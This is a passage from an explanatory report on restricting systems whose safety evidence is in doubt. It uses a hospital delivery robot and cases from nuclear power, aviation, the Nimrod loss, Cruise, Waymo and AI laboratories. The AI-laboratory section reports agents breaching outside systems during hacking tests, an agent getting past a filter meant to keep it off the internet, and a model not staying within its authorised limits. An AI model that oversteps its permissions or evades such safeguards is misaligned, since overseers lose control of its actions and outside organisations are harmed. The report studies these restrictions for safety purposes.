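At 100 crossings a day, about 9,000 people cross the robot's path in three months, so an expiry date is a backup for when the other methods fail, not a replacement for them.

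The review also has to look at the building. Repeating the old trials in the same test corridor will give the same good results even if half of block B is now glass. A sensible compromise is to have somebody walk the robot's routes once a month to check the list of assumptions, and have the engineers repeat the full trials every six months. If the hospital knows that a new clinic will open in January, the claim should expire before the opening.

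Herd and colleagues suggest a gradual version, in which the uncertainty about a claim grows while no new evidence arrives. This suits a confidence score. They leave the details, including how fast the uncertainty should grow, to later work.

### New glass partitions in block B

Suppose all the claims in the robot's safety argument have support when builders replace two solid walls in block B with clear glass. The robot finds obstacles with a laser scanner, and its engineers assumed that the walls would reflect the laser's light back to it. Clear glass lets much of the light through and may reflect the rest in another direction. The robot might brake for somebody safely behind the glass, or mistake a reflection for open corridor. It might also misjudge its position, because its scans no longer match its stored map.

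The work order is the earliest warning, since the builders need one before they start. If nobody passes it on, the robot's data could still reveal the glass through repeated mismatches with the map or unexplained stops in the same place.

The overall incident count would be a poor way to notice the change. Suppose 1 trip in 20 passes the glass, and the incident rate on those trips rises tenfold, from 1 to 10 per 1,000. The overall rate then rises only from 1 to 1.45 per 1,000, and the alarm at 4 incidents sounds in 6% of periods. If the hospital counts incidents beside the glass separately and sets the alarm to sound at a single incident, it detects the problem in 39% of periods, with false alarms in about 5%. But to do that, it has to know that this part of the corridor needs a separate count.

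A nurse who notices the glass on her way to work can report it before the robot's first delivery. The hospital then knows the environment has changed and shouldn't wait for evidence that the change is dangerous.

| Claim | After the nurse's report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| C1: stops before touching a person | Suspended | The trials took place between solid walls. |
| C2: operator can halt it within 5 seconds | Stands if the glass has no metal coating; otherwise suspended | A metal coating can weaken the wireless signal. |
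| C3: parks clear of fire doors | Suspended | The robot uses its stored map to find a place to park. |
| T: acceptably safe without an escort | Suspended | T needs C1 and C3. |

The safety officer may be able to restore C1, C3 and T for block A the same day, because nothing has changed there. The old trials from block B still count towards C1 in block A if the corridors in the two blocks were alike before the builders arrived.

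For block B itself, the hospital might hope to reuse some of the old evidence. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, argue that people too often keep all their old evidence after a change or discard all of it. In their example, a self-driving car has driven in winter without a failure and now has to drive in the same city in summer. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter, partly because difficult conditions make up 9% of summer situations and 14% of winter ones. They then calculate the lowest confidence in the car consistent with their assumptions.

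After 200 summer situations without a failure, confidence that the car fails in no more than 1 summer situation in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this minimum to about 89.9%, roughly as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would. Further winter driving raises it less and less.

The calculation requires good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. The hospital has no such reason, since glass may be harder for the laser to detect than a solid wall. The engineers will have to run new crossings beside the partitions.

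### False suspensions and missed changes

If the glass turns out to be harmless, the hospital will have suspended C1 unnecessarily. Carrying medicines by hand for three days would take 36 hours of porters' work. If the hospital ignores the report and the glass is dangerous, the robot may injure a patient.

Let p be the chance that a doubt is right, F the cost of a needless suspension and M the cost of missing a real change. Suspending the claim is the better choice if

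p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real change is 50 times as bad as a needless suspension, the hospital should suspend the claim whenever the doubt has more than about a 2% chance of being right. But for doubts just above this threshold, about 50 in every 51 suspensions would be needless.

Even a fairly strict alarm is usually wrong if real changes are rare. Suppose the incident rate triples in 1 period out of 50. Over 1,000 periods, an alarm that sounds at 4 incidents will sound about 7 times for a real change and 19 times by chance, so roughly one alarm in four is genuine. If it sounds at 2 incidents, only about one alarm in 17 is genuine.

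Making an alarm more sensitive can make the hospital slower to react, because staff may stop responding to an alarm that is wrong 16 times out of 17. If they ignored six in ten alarms, the sensitive alarm would lead to action in only 32% of the periods with a tripled rate (0.80 × 0.40). The alarm at 4 incidents would lead to action in 35% of those periods if staff always responded to it.

Herd and colleagues suggest waiting until a drop in confidence has lasted for a set time or number of observations. This is reasonable for late deliveries or unexplained stops in an empty corridor, but it is a bad rule for C1 after a collision, because the hospital shouldn't wait for a second one. If a count is borderline, the hospital could instead send somebody to look at the corridor that morning. A collision or a known change to the building suspends the claim at once.

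The hospital should also record which alarms were genuine, so that it can improve or remove those that never are. Loba and colleagues allow thresholds to be recalibrated, which is sometimes the right response but is also an easy way to silence an inconvenient alarm. In the taxiing example, Denney and Pai keep counting failures by the original definition after the operators have loosened the safeguard, because otherwise the 4 failures in 10 might have disappeared from the record. The hospital could likewise keep showing the result under the old threshold beside the new one, and require the safety officer's approval for any change to a threshold.

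## How have industries restricted systems whose safety evidence was in doubt?

The hospital's rules are invented, but several industries already restrict systems whose safety they cannot fully show. Nuclear plants and airlines do so every day under written rules. Regulators and companies have also restricted driverless cars and AI models, usually after something went wrong. None of them uses the four claim states, and some of their practices resemble those states only loosely. For example, an airline's rules mostly cover equipment known to be broken, whereas a suspended claim is one that nobody has rechecked.

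### Nuclear power: every fault has a deadline

The licence of a US power reactor includes technical specifications, which set out the least equipment the plant needs for safe operation. If the plant falls below that minimum, the company must shut down the reactor or take the remedial actions that the specifications permit, according to the NRC's *Operability Guidance*. (The NRC is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator.)

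A typical entry concerns the emergency diesel generators, which power the safety equipment if the plant loses its connection to the grid. Under the NRC's standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors, a plant with two generators has these deadlines when one is out of order:

| Deadline | Required action |
|---|---|
| Within 1 hour, then every 8 hours | Check the plant's connections to the grid. |
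| Within 24 hours | Show that the same fault doesn't affect the other generator, or test that generator. |
| Within 72 hours | Restore the broken generator. |
| Within 6 hours of missing a deadline | Bring the reactor to hot standby, in which it no longer produces power. |

Another action covers pumps and other equipment whose backup is also out of order. Individual plants may have different times in their own licences.

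The 72-hour limit keeps the chance of losing all power small. In an invented example, the grid connection fails once in 20 years and the remaining generator fails to start on 1 attempt in 50. The chance of losing all power is then about 1 in 1,000 over a year with one generator, but about 8 in a million over 72 hours. The deadline limits only the time at risk. The remaining generator may have the same problem as the first, such as bad fuel, so the specifications also require a check on it within 24 hours.

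This entry applies once the plant knows that a generator is out of order. Engineers often find less clear signs of trouble, such as a bearing that runs hotter than usual. The NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), a manual for the agency's inspectors, describes how a plant decides whether such equipment is still "operable". Equipment is operable if it can do its safety job and everything it needs to do that job, such as power, cooling water and lubrication, also works.

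1. Once a senior operator has declared a piece of equipment operable, the plant presumes that it stays operable. Regular tests support this presumption.
2. When someone finds a problem, the plant assesses what the problem does to the equipment's safety function. The presumption is lost only if the effect is more than trivial, or would be in the kind of accident the equipment is there for.
3. If the presumption is lost, the plant needs a further reason to keep relying on the equipment. Engineers may prepare the analysis, but a licensed senior operator on shift makes the decision. The analysis has to assume that the accident happens.
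4. The operator declares the equipment operable if there is "reasonable assurance" that it can do its job, and inoperable otherwise. In the second case, the deadlines apply.

The manual allows "no indeterminate state of operability", so a plant cannot leave a generator marked "unresolved" for months. In practice, the generator's operability is still in doubt between the second and fourth steps, and the plant treats the generator as operable during that time. The NRC wants the assessment done "without undue delay" but does not specify a number of hours.

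At a nuclear plant, a question or concern doesn't by itself remove the presumption, even if it comes from an NRC inspector, whereas the hospital suspends a claim on a credible doubt before anyone has investigated it. An inspector who disagrees with an operator about the hot bearing, for example, needs credible technical evidence that the operator didn't consider, such as an overlooked temperature trend or a limit in the manufacturer's manual. If the two still disagree, the inspector takes the matter to NRC management.

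The nuclear rule is easier to defend for a generator than it would be for the robot. The plant tests its generators regularly and usually has a second one, and an unnecessary reactor shutdown carries its own risks. The NRC can temporarily choose not to enforce a requirement if, for example, a shutdown during severe weather would strain an already weakened grid. The hospital has a shorter test record, no second system to stop the robot if C1 is false, and porters as a safe alternative. If it copied the presumption of operability, it would keep the robot running past the new glass partitions until somebody showed that the partitions mattered.

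Other parts of the nuclear practice would suit the hospital well. A plant may adopt compensatory measures to keep equipment operable, monitor it more closely or make it operable again, but the measures should be simple and add little to the operators' burden. If a measure temporarily changes the plant or its procedures, the company must also check what else that change affects. This is close to Srivastava's point that every intervention is a new claim.

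A plant can't restore confidence in its equipment by repeating a failed test until it passes. It has to find the cause of the failure first. If a test requires engineers to disable equipment, that equipment counts as inoperable while it is disabled, even if nobody thinks anything is wrong with it.

### Aviation: the argument comes before the fault

An airliner can often fly safely with something broken. US rules forbid an aircraft from taking off with broken instruments or equipment unless it has an approved minimum equipment list and a letter authorising the list's use, with some exceptions (eCFR, *Inoperative instruments and equipment*). The list names the items that may be broken and the conditions for flying without them.

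Airlines have used minimum equipment lists, which specify the items that can be out of service during a flight, since 1953. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, had concluded that an aircraft didn't need every item in its certified design to be working to keep the same level of safety. The lists are meant to let an aircraft fly with a broken item only for the minimum time until the item can be repaired.

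Each airline bases its list on a master list for the type of aircraft. EASA (2014), the European regulator, specifies that an entry in the master list gives the number of items installed, the number required and the category of repair deadline. An entry might show that an aircraft has two air-conditioning units but needs only one if the crew stays below a certain altitude. The FAA's *AC 120-125* (2023) advises airlines to make such conditions specific, for the same reason that the hospital should write "dry floors, up to 1.0 m/s" instead of "normal corridors".

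Sassofia (2017), an aviation training company, lists four categories of deadline:

| Category | Time allowed for the repair |
|---|---|
| A | As stated in the entry |
| B | 3 calendar days |
| C | 10 calendar days |
| D | 120 calendar days |

The day of discovery doesn't count for categories B, C and D, so a category B fault found on Monday must be repaired by the end of Thursday.

The US rules for aircraft in shared-ownership programmes, which RisingUp reproduces, exclude from the list any equipment that the certification rules require and that is essential for safe operation under all conditions. They also generally exclude equipment that must be working under an airworthiness directive, which is an order to correct an unsafe condition. An aircraft on which such equipment has failed may still be able to fly under a special permit, for example to reach a repair base.

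Specialists have already made and checked the argument for flying with one air-conditioning unit, so the crew doesn't have to judge from scratch whether the flight is safe while 180 passengers wait at the gate. In the terms of the hospital example, the airline withdraws the claim that both units work and relies on a narrower claim that already has support and an end date. The hospital would be preparing the same kind of fallback if it tested the porter's handle before anyone doubted C1.

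Minimum equipment lists work less well for faults that are unexpected or hidden. If a required item is broken and the list doesn't cover it, the aircraft stays on the ground by default. But the list doesn't help if the crew doesn't know that a sensor is giving false readings, or if the doubt concerns the design of the whole fleet. Two broken items may also be acceptable separately but dangerous together, so EASA requires the introduction to each master list to address multiple faults.

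### The Nimrod's open hazards

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct in the lower fuselage.

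Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case and a Ministry of Defence team did the third, with the engineering company QinetiQ as independent adviser. When BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004, 40% of the hazards were still "open" and 30% were "unclassified", according to the review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Some hazards were in both groups, including H73, a fire caused by the hot-air duct.

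An open hazard is much like an unresolved claim, because nobody has yet shown that the danger is under control. Hazards can acceptably be open while work is in progress, and *Hazard Log*, guidance from the Ministry of Defence, even recommends recording them as "open". The problem with the Nimrod was that marking a hazard "open" did not restrict flying.

The label also didn't lead anyone to finish the analysis properly. At the handover meetings, BAE Systems gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately didn't reveal how many hazards were still open. The ministry's team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed it off without reading any of them. The team later worked through the remaining hazards and, before the accident, changed H73 from open to "Tolerable", on what the review called a "manifestly inadequate" basis.

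People who flew or repaired the aircraft could have corrected several of the mistakes. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* lists some of them:

- The safety case relied on a fire detection and suppression system in the area where the fire later started. That area had no such system.
- It assumed that the hot-air duct was in use only when the engines started, although crews routinely used it throughout the flight.
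- It put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours. In 1988 the records showed 30 such leaks in a year, and by 2006 there was about one a fortnight.

Staff at the Nimrod's base, RAF Kinloss, didn't know the original safety case existed, and the only computer with full access to it was at a BAE Systems site. Nobody was monitoring the trend in leaks either, according to the review chapter reproduced in UKMAMSOBA's *XV230 Chapter 13*. The chapter also describes severe financial targets and repeated reorganisation in those years.

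All this rested on an assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for 30 years. Haddon-Cave (2013), in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, calls this a "big mistake". When the safety case was finished, the fleet had flown for only about 16 of those years with permanent equipment for refuelling in the air, which BAE Systems' predecessor had fitted in about 1989. A hot-air duct had also already ruptured on another Nimrod in November 2004.

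While hazard H73 was open, the RAF could have restricted how the aircraft flew, such as by banning air-to-air refuelling or use of the hot-air duct in flight. If the review is right about the likely cause, either restriction would have kept overflowing fuel from reaching a hot duct. Both would have hampered the RAF in the middle of a war, but far less than grounding the fleet.

But such a rule would not have been enough by itself, because the ministry's team could have lifted the restriction the same way it closed the hazard, by writing "Tolerable" beside H73. A restriction would also have given people another reason to close hazards quickly. The review puts more weight on the quality of the work, and concludes that a careful safety case would have found the fire risk and prevented the loss. The hospital needs both the restriction and a reviewer who reads the evidence before lifting it.

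### Driverless cars: who can take back the permit?

A regulator can suspend a permit only if the law requires one, and US states differ on whether it does. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues, 2026, preprint) compares nine states and the District of Columbia as of January 2026. It lists California, Pennsylvania, Texas and the District as requiring companies to get permission before they operate driverless vehicles. In Arizona and Washington, companies certify themselves, submit a safety plan and report on their operations. Georgia and North Carolina rely on registration, insurance and ordinary traffic and vehicle law.

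The permits also differ in how closely they depend on what was approved. California ties its approval to a certified operating domain and issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial service. In Pennsylvania, the developer defines the operating domain and must reapply to expand it. Approval there has no end date, but it no longer permits operation after a material change. The District of Columbia limits vehicles to mapped areas, requires a safety driver and can order vehicles off the road for unusual events. Texas doesn't define an operating domain.

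On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and driverless service with immediate effect. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October, a human driver there had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise denied withholding anything.

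The suspension still allowed Cruise to test its cars in California with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars so that they would stay where they were after a crash of this kind, as the hospital robot should.

The suspension had no end date. The department told Cruise what it had to do to apply for reinstatement, but Cruise never got its driverless permits back, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024. In the hospital's terms, the claim went from suspended to withdrawn because the company gave it up before anyone completed a re-review.

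Drivers in Texas must stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing. By 20 November 2025, the Austin school district had counted 19 times since the start of the school year that cars from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, had illegally passed its buses. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during the morning and afternoon hours when pupils get on and off, but Waymo declined.

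The district had little power to insist because, as Ahsan and colleagues note, Texas law prohibits local governments from regulating driverless vehicles. The federal road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, had opened an inquiry in October after a video showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, but an inquiry does not by itself take cars off the road.

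Waymo instead relied on fixing the software. It finished an update by 17 November, but the district recorded more violations afterwards. In December the company filed a recall for the software in more than 3,000 cars. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation.

The district's limit would have protected pupils at those hours whether or not the software worked, while relying on the update required evidence that it had worked. Calculating a failure rate requires the number of stopped buses the cars met as well as the 19 violations. By the earlier formula, Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a violation to show, with 95% confidence, that its updated cars fail less than once in 1,000 encounters.

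The district's limit also had a drawback, since people would have had no Waymo taxis for several hours a day. If they had driven themselves instead, they might also have passed stopped buses. A fair comparison would need the violation rate for human drivers on the same streets as well as the number of Waymo's violations.

### AI laboratories that restrict themselves

AI companies have recently paused work voluntarily. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests,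 stopped external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). In *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), the Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer.

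OpenAI also dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Reuters summarised in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions resemble the suspension of a claim, although OpenAI didn't describe them that way. The company had relied on its filters to keep agents off the internet. When one agent got past them, OpenAI restricted the activity that depended on this protection. The limit also addressed the danger, because a model without tools can't send anything to another computer by itself. Shelving a release was probably easier than withdrawing a model that customers already depended on.

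The conditions for restarting are less reassuring. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. That leaves the company to judge its own evidence, whereas the hospital's safety officer works outside the team that wants to run the robot. The earlier restart also gives some reason for caution, because OpenAI resumed its largest run on 28 August with additional safeguards, and an agent still got past the filter about three weeks later. The two events may have involved different training runs.

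### Comparing the restrictions

| Case | Who could impose the limit? | How fast did it take effect? | Did it block the harm? | What lifted it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor with one working generator | The plant's operators, under rules set by the regulator | As soon as the operator declared the fault | Partly; the second generator remained | Repair and proof that the generator works |
| Airliner with a listed fault | The crew and the airline, under an approved list | Before the next take-off | Yes, if the list was right | Repair before the deadline |
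| Nimrod | The RAF and the Ministry of Defence | No limit before the accident | No | Nothing to lift; the team rated the hazard "Tolerable" |
| Cruise | California's Department of Motor Vehicles | 22 days after the collision, then at once | Yes, for driverless cars in California | Nothing; the company gave up the service |
| Waymo in Austin | Waymo itself; the school district could only ask | Waymo declined the requested limit | No; violations continued after the update | Nothing to lift |
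| OpenAI, September 2026 | OpenAI | At once for the affected run, within five days for other work | Yes, for the work it paused | OpenAI's own confidence in new safeguards |

The nuclear and aviation limits took effect fastest because people had agreed on them before the fault occurred. The shift operator and the crew didn't have to persuade anyone that a broken generator or air-conditioning unit mattered. California already had the legal power to suspend Cruise, but it first had to find out what had happened. It accused the company of making that harder. If the hospital depends on the supplier's account of a collision, it could lose weeks in the same way, so it should have its own access to the robot's logs.

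A quick software update is not enough on its own. If the hospital installed version 4.3 after a collision and let the robot continue its rounds, as Waymo did with its update, nothing would protect patients from a failure in the new version.

The requirements for lifting a limit also vary widely. If the limit was imposed because a generator failed, the generator has to work again, which a test can confirm in an afternoon. No single test could show whether Cruise's cars were safe or whether OpenAI's agents will stay within their limits. In such cases, whoever imposes the limit has to say in advance what evidence would be enough to lift it, or the decision will depend on how much people want the system back.

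These six cases are not representative. Nimrod and Cruise are well known because people died or were badly hurt, while restrictions that prevent accidents don't lead to inquiry reports. The nuclear and aviation rules also developed over decades, around equipment whose faults engineers understand fairly well. Writing a list of acceptable faults for an AI agent is harder because its developers may not know in advance how it will fail.
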